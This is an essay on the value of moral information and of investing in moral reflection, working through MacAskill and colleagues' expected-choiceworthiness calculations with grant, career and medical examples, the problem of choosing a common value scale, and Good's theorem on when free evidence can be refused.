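# The value of moral information and investment in moral reflection

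## Moral information and why it might be worth paying for

People often have to choose between careers, grants or policies without knowing which moral view is right. Further study, argument or experience can change their minds, which can lead to a better choice. The value of moral information measures how much better the choice would be on average. Reflection takes time and money, so this measure can help people judge how much of each to spend on it.

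*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of a foundation head with $10 million to give away, who could buy bed nets against malaria or fund campaigns that press egg producers to stop keeping hens in cages. In the example, which uses figures close to real ones, $100 spent on nets gives very poor people about one extra year of healthy life, while $100 spent on the campaigns lets 3,800 hens live outside a cage for a year, roughly a laying hen's whole life. Even if she trusts both figures completely, she doesn't know what to fund, because she doesn't know how much a hen's year outside a cage matters compared with a healthy year of human life, and she can't find that out by auditing either charity. She should fund the campaigns if it matters more than 1/3,800 as much, and the nets if it matters less.

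### Choosing while unsure

Her problem is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are right rather than about ordinary facts. The two are easy to confuse when thinking about animals. How much pain a caged hen feels is an empirical question, but someone who knew all the relevant biology and psychology would still face the moral question of whether that pain matters.

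A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons why even a decent person's moral credences should not be close to 0 or 1, where she would have little left to learn. Ethics is hard, and a mistake about a single consideration can overturn a whole view. Equally thoughtful and well-read people disagree about it. And people tend to be overconfident. In research cited in the paper, people who call themselves 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies needed questions with checkable answers, and nobody can score moral beliefs that way, so applying their results to ethics is an extrapolation. Still, it's hard to see why people would judge their own reliability well only in ethics.

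A person who divides their credence among several moral theories needs to know how strongly each theory favours each option, which is called the option's choiceworthiness. Some theories only rank the options. Others allow at least rough judgements of how much better one option is than another, so numbers can represent choiceworthiness under those theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it.

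MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), illustrates the rule with a small case. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients who have the same illness: a man and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would completely cure either the man or both chimpanzees. If she splits it three ways, the man recovers to 99% of full health and each chimpanzee to 50%. Susan has credence 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and credence 0.5 that it has the same value as human welfare. A full cure is worth 100 points if the patient's welfare has moral value.

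| Option | Chimpanzees don't count (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzees count equally (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vial to the man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the vial | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Whole vial to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The figure for splitting is 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 199 = 149. (MacAskill's table has a 0 for treating only the man if chimpanzees count, which looks like a slip, since the man recovers either way. Splitting scores highest with either number.) Oddly, splitting isn't the best option on either view, so Susan can be certain that something else would have been better. But splitting falls only one point short of the best option whichever view is true, whereas each of the other options has an even chance of falling a hundred points short.

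The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists several rivals to MEC, including My Favorite Theory, the rule that one should follow whichever moral theory one finds most credible. That rule looks reckless when one has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is trivial and 49% in a theory on which it is an atrocity. Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule but has since abandoned it, because it can recommend one series of choices when another available series is better in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously.

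Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden disagree more deeply. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her moral doubts. If they are right, an average over moral theories doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. Moral inquiry would presumably still have some value, since a person who knows the true principles is better placed to follow them, but MEC could no longer quantify that value.

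Averaging across theories also requires a common scale, and it's often unclear what that scale should be. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an ordinary morality on which a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Someone who comes to believe that all animals are equal could either raise animals to the human level or lower humans to the animal level. Both views treat humans and animals alike, but far more is at stake on the view that raises animals. In the foundation example, they stipulate that a healthy human year has the same value whichever view of hens is true. If the human year instead lost most of its value on the view that favours hens, the foundation would gain much less by discovering that this view is correct. Any estimate of the value of moral information depends on an assumption of this sort.

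### What counts as moral information

MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything that ought to make a person who acquires it change her belief, or her degree of belief, in at least one fundamental moral proposition. Arguments, experiences, intuitions about imagined cases, and knowledge of moral facts can all qualify.

"Moral information" is admittedly an unusual term. It is meant to be almost entirely neutral about what morality is and how anyone comes to know it. Someone who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks can take it to mean evidence about those facts, while someone who believes that morality comes down to what she would want if she were fully rational can take it to mean evidence about that. MacAskill assumes only that moral claims can be true or false and that people can have better or worse evidence for them, which leaves open whether there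 are moral facts in any stronger sense. The term is harder to reconcile with non-cognitivism, which holds, roughly, that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that non-cognitivists have a very hard time explaining what moral uncertainty is.

The word "should" is important in this definition. A persuasive but bad argument may well shift a person's credences, but it isn't moral information, because it ought not to have shifted them. A good argument is moral information even if she dismisses it. A change of mind is therefore at best a rough sign that somebody has learned something.

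The other word is "fundamental", which is missing from the version in MacAskill's thesis. Without it, the definition is too broad. A study showing that caged hens suffer more than anyone had supposed should raise a person's credence that cages are wrong, which is a moral proposition. But the study is empirical information, and it doesn't change her view of how much suffering matters, or whose. One event can supply both empirical and moral information. A visitor to an egg farm may learn how the birds behave, and may also feel for the first time that their distress matters in its own right.

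Foundations buy a good deal of empirical information but, according to MacAskill and colleagues, almost never buy moral information. A typical foundation picks a cause, such as education or climate change, and tries hard to get the most out of its money within that cause, but spends very little on deciding which cause to pick. MacAskill and colleagues name one notable exception, the grantmaker Good Ventures, which is advised by the Open Philanthropy Project.

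### When learning is worth something

Information of either kind improves a decision only if there is some chance that it will change the decision. Suppose the head of the foundation, averaging over the moral views she takes seriously, puts a hen's year outside a cage at 1/20,000 of a healthy human year. She then reads an argument that rightly moves her to 1/10,000. She has doubled the weight she gives to hens, and she will still buy nets, because she is nowhere near 1/3,800. For the purposes of this grant the argument was worth nothing. It would be worth nothing, too, if her board were going to insist on nets whatever she concluded. (She may value the understanding for its own sake, or sleep better for having looked into the matter. The analysis leaves such benefits aside.)

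The value of information depends on how good the decision would have been without it, as well as on whether it changes the decision. Suppose Susan could find out, before treating anyone, whether chimpanzees count. She would then abandon her plan to split the vial. Half the time she would give it all to the man and score 100, and half the time she would give it all to the chimpanzees and score 200, for an average of 150. The compromise of splitting it already gave her 149, so the answer is worth only one point to her. If the drug couldn't be split, her best option without the answer would score 100, and the answer would be worth 50. Moral information is therefore most valuable to people whose options force them to act on one view alone.

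The value of moral information also grows with the stakes. If every payoff in a decision becomes ten times larger, so does the gain from choosing correctly, and so does the amount it makes sense to pay for guidance. The price of that guidance need not rise. A foundation with $100 million and one with $10 million can buy the same books on animal ethics for the same price, but the larger foundation gets ten times as much value from them if its grants do ten times as much good. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the value of information from its price. If a few years of study would teach a student most of what she needs to know to choose a career, what she learns is worth more than what she gives up to learn it.

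### From decision analysis to ethics

The method comes from decision analysis, which developed at Harvard and Stanford in the 1960s to help people make better choices under uncertainty. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) trace its early history in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published a detailed mathematical treatment in 1961, and Ronald Howard first used the name in 1966. Raiffa's 1968 textbook, *Decision Analysis*, gave a practical introduction to decision trees and subjective probabilities. In a memoir with the same main title, Raiffa recalled that supervising a dissertation on drilling decisions by oil and gas operators had convinced him that statistical decision theory was too confining.

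MacAskill observed that, to his knowledge, people had only used the standard analysis from Raiffa's textbook to value empirical information. They calculated what it was worth to know how the world would turn out, and assumed one way of valuing the outcomes. His thesis chapter "The Value of Moral Philosophy" applied the same reasoning to doubts about the values themselves, using an early version of the choice between malaria and chickens. Near the end, it answered the objection that moral inquiry never delivers certainty. The 2020 book devotes a section to that problem and calculates how much the value of the inquiry falls as it becomes less reliable. Some people outside universities also took up the idea. On the forum LessWrong, MichaelA (2019), in *Moral uncertainty*, planned to use work on the value of information to decide which moral or empirical learning to prioritise, but got busy with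 other things.

MacAskill and colleagues end their book by claiming that further normative research is "one of the most important moral priorities of our time". This claim depends on how much is at stake, how reliable moral inquiry is, and whether anyone acts on its findings.

They argue from history that the stakes are high. Past generations committed terrible wrongs, including slavery and the subjection of women, with the support of the common moral opinion of their day. It would be very surprising if the present generation were the first to have even broadly the right outlook. Correcting that outlook now would also affect everything society does afterwards, yet they estimate that the world spends a vanishingly small share of its income on looking for such corrections.

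They say much less about reliability. Looking at the last few hundred years of work in ethics, they find it "hard not to believe that we have made significant progress", and they add little else. That is weak support for an assumption the argument depends heavily on, since in their own foundation example a moderate drop in reliability makes the inquiry worthless.

On whether anyone would act on the answer, they grant that the median moral philosopher may have almost no effect on the world, but they think the average effect is very large because a few have had so much: Locke on the American Revolution, Mill on women's suffrage, Marx on socialism and communism, and Peter Singer on animal rights. These examples are good evidence that moral philosophy can change societies, but much weaker evidence that it moves them towards the truth. Locke and Marx disagreed fundamentally about private property,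 so at least one of them was wrong about it despite being hugely influential. In 2014, MacAskill warned that a philosopher who spreads "seductive but poor arguments" might do immense harm. He also drew a more modest conclusion then, that moral philosophy can be very valuable but research in it isn't necessarily the best use of anyone's time. Someone convinced of its value might do better to earn money and pay others to do it.

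## How to calculate the value of moral information

The expected value of a piece of information is the expected value of the decision someone would make with it, minus that of the decision she would make without it. MacAskill and colleagues introduce the calculation with Jonny, an ice-cream seller who can reserve a stall at the beach for $10. On a sunny day he would sell fifty cones at a profit of $1 each, which leaves him $40 ahead. On a rainy day he would sell nothing and lose the $10. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15 on average, and he should reserve it. If he could get a perfect forecast first, he would reserve the stall only when it was going to be sunny, for an average of 0.5 × $40 = $20. The forecast is worth the difference, $20 − $15 = $5.

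In the moral version, theories take the place of the weather and choiceworthiness takes the place of money. For an inquiry that could end in several different findings, the formula is:

V = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × maxₐ [ Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(a) ] − maxₐ [ Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a) ]

Each Tᵢ is a moral theory she takes seriously, C(Tᵢ) is her present credence in it, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to it. The part after the minus sign is the expected choiceworthiness of the option that MEC recommends now. The part before the minus sign repeats that calculation for every finding Iⱼ the inquiry might produce, using C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ), the credence she ought to have in each theory after that finding. It then averages the results, weighting each by C(Iⱼ), her present credence that the inquiry will produce Iⱼ.

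The formula assumes MEC, and it assumes that she revises her credences correctly and then does what she concludes she ought to do. Under those assumptions, free information normally can't have negative value, though Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, describes a case of doubt about risk-taking in which MEC implies that one shouldn't consult an infallible oracle.

### The $10 million grant

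The foundation head with $10 million can buy 100,000 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life) by paying for bed nets, or she can fund campaigns that give 380 million hens one year each outside a cage. MacAskill and colleagues suppose she is 99% sure that getting a hen out of a cage has no value, and has 1% credence that a hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY. If the second view is true, the hen campaigns are worth 3.8 million QALYs. To keep things simple, they also suppose she is certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

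| Option | Hens don't matter (credence 0.99) | Hens matter (credence 0.01) | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hen campaigns | 0 | 3,800,000 | 38,000 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 100,000 | 3,800,000 | 137,000 |

Without more information, she should buy nets. There is a 1% chance that perfect information would lead her to spend the money on the hens instead, gaining 3.7 million QALYs. Otherwise it would confirm her choice and gain nothing, so its expected value is 37,000 QALYs. Since nets provide a QALY for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the information, on top of her $10 million.

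If she has to pay for the research out of the $10 million, the limit is lower. Every dollar she gives away after learning the truth does 1.37 times as much good, on average, as a dollar she gives away now. She breaks even if she has 1/1.37, or 73%, of her budget left, so she should spend at most 27% on finding out. The percentage is the same for any budget, as long as neither charity has diminishing returns.

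In MacAskill's thesis, which uses different grants and a different value for hens, the figure is about 38%. Both percentages are for a hypothetical foundation. MacAskill and colleagues made up the credences and say only that these could have represented, in a very simplified form, the views of Open Philanthropy's leadership at one time.

The value of perfect information depends heavily on her 1% credence that hens matter. If her credence were 0.1%, the information would be worth 3,700 QALYs, and if it were 2%, 74,000. The value peaks at about 97,000 when her credence is 1 in 38, or 2.6%, because nets and hens then have the same expected value. Above 2.6% she would fund the hens anyway, so information would help only if it showed that hens don't matter, in which case she would switch to nets and gain 100,000 QALYs.

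Some funders have wanted to do this calculation for ethics as a whole. *Calculating the cost-effectiveness of research into foundational moral questions*, a project idea from a foundation concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, proposes working out how much expected value the world loses by not knowing which moral theory is correct. According to the proposal, it is unclear how cost-effective trying to find out would be.

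### When the answer may be wrong

No inquiry will make her certain about hens. Suppose instead that she can survey the philosophical literature on animals to see which side has the stronger arguments, and that she expects this method to give the right answer 90% of the time. She can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in light of evidence, to work out what her new credence should be.

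There is a 1% chance that hens matter, and a 90% chance of a favourable verdict in the literature if they do, so the probability of a correct favourable verdict is 0.9%. There is a 99% chance that hens don't matter, and a 10% chance of a favourable verdict in that case, so the probability of a mistaken one is 9.9%. The total probability of a favourable verdict is therefore 10.8%. Hens matter in only 0.9 of those 10.8 percentage points, so a favourable verdict should raise her credence that they matter from 1% to 8.3%. An unfavourable verdict should lower it to 0.11%.

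After a favourable verdict she would still think it about 92% likely that hens don't matter. She should switch to them all the same. At a credence of 8.3% the campaigns have an expected value of about 317,000 QALYs, more than three times that of the nets. The gain from switching is about 217,000 QALYs, and she has a 10.8% chance of making it, so the survey is worth 23,400 QALYs, or 19% of a fixed budget. (The book has 23,263 QALYs, because it rounds her new credence to 8.3% before multiplying. Its figure of 18.5% of the budget is slightly low as well.)

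The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any level of reliability. Call the reliability r. If she switches to hens whenever the literature favours them, she gains 3.7 million QALYs with probability 0.01 × r and loses 100,000 QALYs with probability 0.99 × (1 − r). The value in QALYs is therefore:

37,000r − 99,000(1 − r) = 136,000r − 99,000

When this is negative she should ignore the literature and buy nets, so the survey is worth nothing.

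| Reliability (r) | Chance of a verdict for hens | Credence in hens after it | Value in QALYs | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,400 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

The value reaches zero at r = 99/136, or about 0.728, so she shouldn't pay anything for a source that is right 70% of the time. Below that threshold, even a favourable verdict would leave her credence under the 2.6% at which hens become the better choice, so she would buy nets either way.

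The rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely. MacAskill and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and leave open which error philosophical argument is more likely to produce. The answer would matter a good deal here because she starts out 99% sure that hens don't count, so false alarms have many more chances to occur than missed discoveries. Cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 990 QALYs to the value of the survey, while raising the detection rate by one point adds only 370. If the literature supported the importance of hens only half the time when they do count, but raised a false alarm just 1% of the time when they don't, the survey would be worth about 17,500 QALYs. If it never missed but raised false alarms 40% of the time, the survey would be worth nothing.

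### Sophie's career

Acquiring moral information can also take time. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, a scholarship student from a poor British family. As an aid worker, she would save 100 lives in developing countries over her career but have nothing left over for her relatives. As a lawyer, she would do nothing for people abroad but could improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, with each improvement counting 0.3 times as much as saving a life. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and has 5% credence that both matter equally.

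In the example, a stranger's life is worth 1 unit on the view that favours family. Helping her relatives is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660 units on that view and, by assumption, on the impartial view too. Aid work is worth 100 units on the view that favours family. On the impartial view, each stranger's life is worth 100 units, so aid work is worth 10,000. The expected value of aid work is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595 units, which is less than 660, so as things stand she should become a lawyer.

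If she could learn for certain which view is true, she would have a 5% chance of switching to aid work and gaining 10,000 − 660 = 9,340 units. The information is worth 5% of that, or 467 units. A lawyer's career produces 16.5 units a year over forty years, so 467 units equals 28.3 years of work. If the studying has to fit within the forty years, she should be willing to spend up to 28.3/68.3, or 41.4%, of them on it, which is a little over sixteen years.

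Sophie can also benefit from a much less reliable source than the foundation can. By the same reasoning as the foundation's rule, the information is worth 999r − 532 units to her, which is above zero whenever r is more than about 0.533. At 75% reliability, the foundation should give up about 3% of its budget for the answer, while Sophie should give up about a quarter of her career. This is because her two options start out almost level, at 660 and 595, while the foundation's start at 100,000 and 38,000, so a little evidence is enough to change her choice.

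She should study for at most sixteen years, and that limit is probably too high. People tend to do more good late in their careers, when they have more experience and influence, and someone who starts late has fewer of those years. She should be willing to give up as much as 41.4% of her impact, but she may lose that much by studying for fewer than sixteen years. Some careers may also stop being open to her while she is studying.

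MacAskill and colleagues think that the value is often high even so. They find it perfectly plausible that better moral views could let someone do ten times as much good, for instance if she came to think that future people matter far more than she had supposed. It would then be worth spending half a working life on ethics, even if 80% of a career's impact normally comes in its second half. The arithmetic is correct, since ten times the remaining 20% is twice the original total, but it assumes that the tenfold improvement is certain. If studying ethics might instead leave her no more effective than before, she needs at least a 44% chance of the improvement to break even.

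### How likely is a change of mind?

Nobody can look up r for a year of reading ethics. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a cruder method, which replaces it with two questions. After a given period of investigation, how likely is she to have changed her moral view for good reasons? If she does change it, how much better would her new decision be than the one she would make now? Multiplying the two answers gives a rough value for the investigation. (A full calculation would cover every way in which her view might change, with a probability and a gain for each.)

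To answer the first question, she can look at how many months she has spent on ethics, how many times she has changed her mind, and how much those changes affected her decisions. A beginner can look at other people's experience instead. MacAskill cites his own case, in which philosophical arguments moved him from very high credence that eating factory-farmed animals is permissible to very high credence that it is seriously wrong. What he learned was therefore worth nearly as much to him as perfect information.

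The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that changes like this might be evidence of overconfidence instead of learning. Probability theory gives the objection some force, because a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Someone with 1% credence that hens matter can't consistently expect a 10% chance of becoming 90% sure of it, because that possibility alone would bring the average to at least 9%. The chance can be at most 1 in 90. If people who study ethics often swing from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other, many of them must have been too sure before or must be too sure now.

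These two mistakes have opposite effects on the estimated value of inquiry. If the foundation head was too sure before, and her credence in hens should have been 2% instead of 1%, then perfect information was worth twice as much as she calculated. If she is too sure now, she learned less than she thinks, and counting her change of mind as a gain overstates the value of study.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that people are often overconfident about morality and probably react too strongly to new considerations. But they argue that overconfidence can also keep people from changing their views when they should, and that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make people even more stubborn. Studying moral philosophy also exposes people to more arguments. And some views, such as that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, are more common among philosophers than among the public.

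The point about stubbornness is fair, but it doesn't show which bias is larger. The comparison with the public is weaker, because people who already have unusual moral views may be more likely to take up philosophy. Someone who counts her past changes of mind learns how easily her views change, but she still has to judge how many of those changes were improvements, which raises the question of reliability again.

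### The choice of scale

Sophie's example fixes the value of benefits to her family, and the grant example fixes the value of a healthy human year. The choice of which value to fix can reverse the decision and change the value of information by a large factor.

Suppose the foundation head gives equal credence to two views. On one, a hen's year outside a cage (a hen-year) is worth 1/100 of a QALY, and on the other it is worth 1/10,000 of a QALY. She can hold the value of a QALY fixed and let the value of a hen-year vary, or do the reverse.

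| Held fixed | Option | Hen-year worth 1/100 QALY | Hen-year worth 1/10,000 QALY | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human year (figures in QALYs) | Nets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| | Hen campaigns | 3,800,000 | 38,000 | 1,919,000 |
| | Learn the truth, then choose | 3,800,000 | 100,000 | 1,950,000 |
| Hen-year (figures in millions of hen-years) | Nets | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |
| | Hen campaigns | 380 | 380 | 380 |
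| | Learn the truth, then choose | 380 | 1,000 | 690 |

If she holds the human year fixed, she should fund the hens, and perfect information improves on that by only 1.6%. If she holds the hen-year fixed, she should buy nets, and perfect information adds 37%. Her credences and the facts about the charities are the same in both calculations. With human value fixed, far more is at stake if hens matter a lot, so that possibility dominates the average. With hen value fixed, far more is at stake if hens matter very little, because each human year is then worth 10,000 hen-years. (She couldn't rescale the original example in this way, since a hen-year was worth nothing on one of its two views, and no number of hen-years would then equal a human year.)

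The estimate of sixteen years for Sophie is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose that a stranger's life is worth 1 unit on both views, and that the value of helping her family drops from 660 units to 6.6 if the impartial view is true. A law career then has an expected value of about 627 units, compared with 100 for aid work, and perfect information is worth only 4.67 units. She should give up at most 0.7% of her career, or less than four months, to get that information.

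MacAskill and colleagues face the same problem in an example about diet. Harry can eat chicken or a vegetarian meal that he would enjoy less, and he has some credence that all animals are equal. If equality raises animals to the human level, then on the book's numbers he should avoid chicken once that credence passes 0.9%. If equality lowers humans to the animal level instead, the threshold is about 98.9%. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two versions as different moral theories, and say that ordinary moral argument should largely determine how much credence each deserves. On that view, people would need moral inquiry to help set the scale they use to measure the value of moral inquiry.

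### Two envelopes

This difficulty resembles a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope a person picks, the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. The average of those is 1.25 times as much, so she always seems to have a reason to swap.

Brian Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, applies the puzzle to comparisons between species. Suppose someone can spare either two elephants or one human some pain, and an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (a figure Tomasik knows is outdated but keeps for the example). She gives equal credence to counting every individual equally and to weighting them by brain size. In human units, the two elephants are worth either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so she should help the elephants. In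 units of two elephants, the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should help the human.

Tomasik thinks the puzzle can be solved when the doubt is factual. If someone cares only about the amount of pleasure in a brain, has measured it in humans and is unsure about elephants, she can put her estimates on a single scale and average them. When the doubt is moral, each theory has its own scale. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1,000 leaves its ranking of the options unchanged but gives it a thousand times the influence on the average, and Tomasik sees no correct way to choose the multiplier. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which the theories bargain over how to divide resources. If he is right, the formula gives only arbitrary answers in cases like these.

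Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2018, when it was deciding how to divide money between worldviews, the sets of moral and empirical assumptions behind different kinds of giving. The calculation favoured helping chickens if it held the value of improving a human life fixed, and helping people if it held the value of improving a chicken's life fixed. Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's head, found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

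One possible principle is that people should hold human welfare fixed and adjust their estimates of other animals' welfare. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* argues for this principle in defence of estimates by the research organisation Rethink Priorities of how much welfare different animals are capable of. The post illustrates the problem with a donor who thought one charity did five times as much good as another and learns that it does ten times as much. She still doesn't know whether to think better of the first charity or worse of the second. According to the post, comparisons between humans and other animals don't have this ambiguity, because how much a pricked finger hurts a person doesn't depend on what turns out to be true about neurons.

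A commenter replied that an intelligent alien could reason the same way. If the human and the alien were each unsure how the other's capacity for welfare compared with their own, each could conclude that the other's life was worth more. The post's defenders accept that this is odd, but say the two have different evidence, since each directly knows only their own experience.

Even if that reply succeeds, it covers only part of what the foundation head wants to know. In its estimates, Rethink Priorities assumes that pleasure and pain are what matter, and asks which features of brains and behaviour are signs of them. The answers are empirical information, and introspection doesn't settle the scale for the moral question of whether a hen's pain matters.

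For moral questions, the post suggests instead that two theories can share a scale if they value the same thing for the same reasons. This fits the grant example fairly well. Both of the foundation head's views could value a year of human health for the same reasons and disagree only about hens, so it makes sense to hold the human year fixed. It fits Sophie's case much less well. Her two views could easily agree on why a stranger's life matters and disagree about whether family ties add anything. That would be a reason to hold the stranger's life fixed, which gives her four months of study instead of sixteen years.

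On a common scale, theories with enormous stakes can also make information very valuable, even when they are very improbable. Suppose the foundation head has a credence of one in ten million that a hen-year is worth 1,000 QALYs, and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The hen campaigns again have an expected value of 38,000 QALYs, and perfect information is worth about 38,000. A survey that is right 90% of the time is worth about 24,000, even though a favourable result would leave her credence below one in a million. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who accepts this feature of MEC would have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, which would soon lead them to study comparative religion and mysticism.

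One remedy is to rescale every theory so that the values it assigns to the available options have the same spread, which gives theories with equal credence equal weight. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this for theories that have no common scale. In the original grant example, choosing wrongly would then be equally bad on either view of hens. Perfect information would be worth about 1,000 QALYs instead of 37,000, and the literature would have to be more than 99% reliable to be worth consulting. Baker objects that this method ignores real differences in what is at stake. It would give a theory that requires great sacrifices for the poor no more weight than an equally credible one that recommends taking it easy.

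In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes replacing the values that moral theories assign to options with a person's own desires. She would ask how much she desires each option, supposing that a given theory is true, and average those desires across theories. The strength of her desires would provide the common scale. Two people with the same moral credences and the same options could value the same inquiry quite differently, because one would care more about hens if hens turned out to matter.

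## Whether free moral information can make a decision worse

A literature survey that was right only 70% of the time had zero rather than negative value to the foundation head, because she could ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967. His theorem states that, under certain conditions, someone who can learn something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well as if she had chosen straight away.

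Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. She can calculate his probability of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding him, or from that fact plus much more evidence. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures correctly measure how far their evidence supports a win, so it is unclear why she should prefer to base her bet on the second. Good answered that using the second has the higher expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, as had the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954.

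### The proof

Suppose an inquiry will produce exactly one of several findings, E₁, E₂ and so on. P(Eₖ) is her present credence that it will produce Eₖ, and EU(a | Eₖ) is the expected utility of option a once she has learned Eₖ. The two policies are then worth:

Choose now: maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)

Learn first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ)

Someone who chooses before learning the moral information has to pick one option to cover every possible finding. For any given finding, that option can't be better than the best option given that finding. This holds for each finding, so it also holds on average, and learning first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth strictly more unless one option would be at least as good as the others whatever she found.

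Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise national income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that maximises income there. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because every state does at least as well as it would have under the single regime.

Applied to moral theories, the theorem implies that V, the value of moral information in the formula given earlier, is never below zero.

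This guarantee holds only on average. The foundation's 90% reliable survey is eleven times as likely to make her grant worse as to improve it, and is worth having only because a correct switch gains 37 times as much as a mistaken one loses.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof has five conditions. First, the agent maximises expected utility. Second, she revises her credences by Bayes' rule and knows in advance that she will. Third, neither the inquiry nor her choice affects which state of the world she is in. Fourth, the inquiry is free. Fifth, her utilities are fixed, so an option is worth the same in a given state whether or not she has learned anything.

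Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the third condition with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, so the match is useless when he needs it.

In ethics, fixed utilities also require a fixed scale. If reading moral philosophy led the foundation head to hold the value of a hen's year constant instead of a human year's, she could reverse her grant without having learned anything about hens. (Reflection might also change what she values instead of informing her about it, and the theorem doesn't cover that.)

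The condition about Bayes' rule can be relaxed, which matters because moral experience rarely gives someone a definite proposition to add to her evidence. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, which only shifts credences. Skyrms showed that the theorem needs no description of the learning experience at all, which may consist only of thinking. It does require a kind of trust in one's future credences. Suppose someone learns only that a year from now she will be 80% confident that hens matter. If learning this would make her 80% confident now, she regards the coming year as a year of learning, and the theorem applies. If she would instead conclude that her new friends had talked her into it, the theorem doesn't apply. Ulysses failed this test before he met the Sirens, because he expected their song to convince him that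 the rocks were harmless but didn't take that as a sign that they were.

Skyrms also warns against applying the theorem repeatedly. A person who could always postpone her choice to learn something more for free would never act if she always did so. Each decision to wait would look right, but always waiting would be worse than choosing at once.

### Caution about risk

Expected utility theory lets people dislike risk only if additional goods matter less to them the more they have. Many people also seem to dislike risk in another way. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, describe a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can take a certain $1,000 or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people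 take the certain $1,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,000 in the second. Expected utility theory forbids this combination because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options.

Now suppose she can find out beforehand whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the two choices become identical, so in one of them she will have to abandon the option she now prefers, and there she would rather not know. Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that under every theory that permits such preferences, it is sometimes better to refuse free evidence. In the tax analogy, a government that also cares about equality between states may do worse by its own standards if it optimises state by state.

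Lara Buchak has developed one such theory. The chooser values an option by starting from its worst possible outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In a standard example, the function squares the probability, so unlikely gains get much less weight than they would if weighted by the probability itself.

Suppose the foundation head follows this rule, and someone offers her a free survey that is right 99% of the time. Buying nets immediately gives her 100,000 QALYs for certain. If the survey favours hens, her credence that they matter will rise from 1% to 50%. The campaigns will then score 0.5² × 3.8 million, or 950,000, and she will fund them. The survey therefore offers a 0.99% chance of 3.8 million QALYs, a 0.99% chance of nothing, and otherwise the 100,000 she could have had anyway. Its score is:

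0.9901² × 100,000 + 0.0099² × 3,700,000 ≈ 98,400

That is less than 100,000, so she should refuse the survey. She should also refuse any other free survey between about 95% and 99.8% reliable. She would ignore a less reliable one and should welcome a more reliable one.

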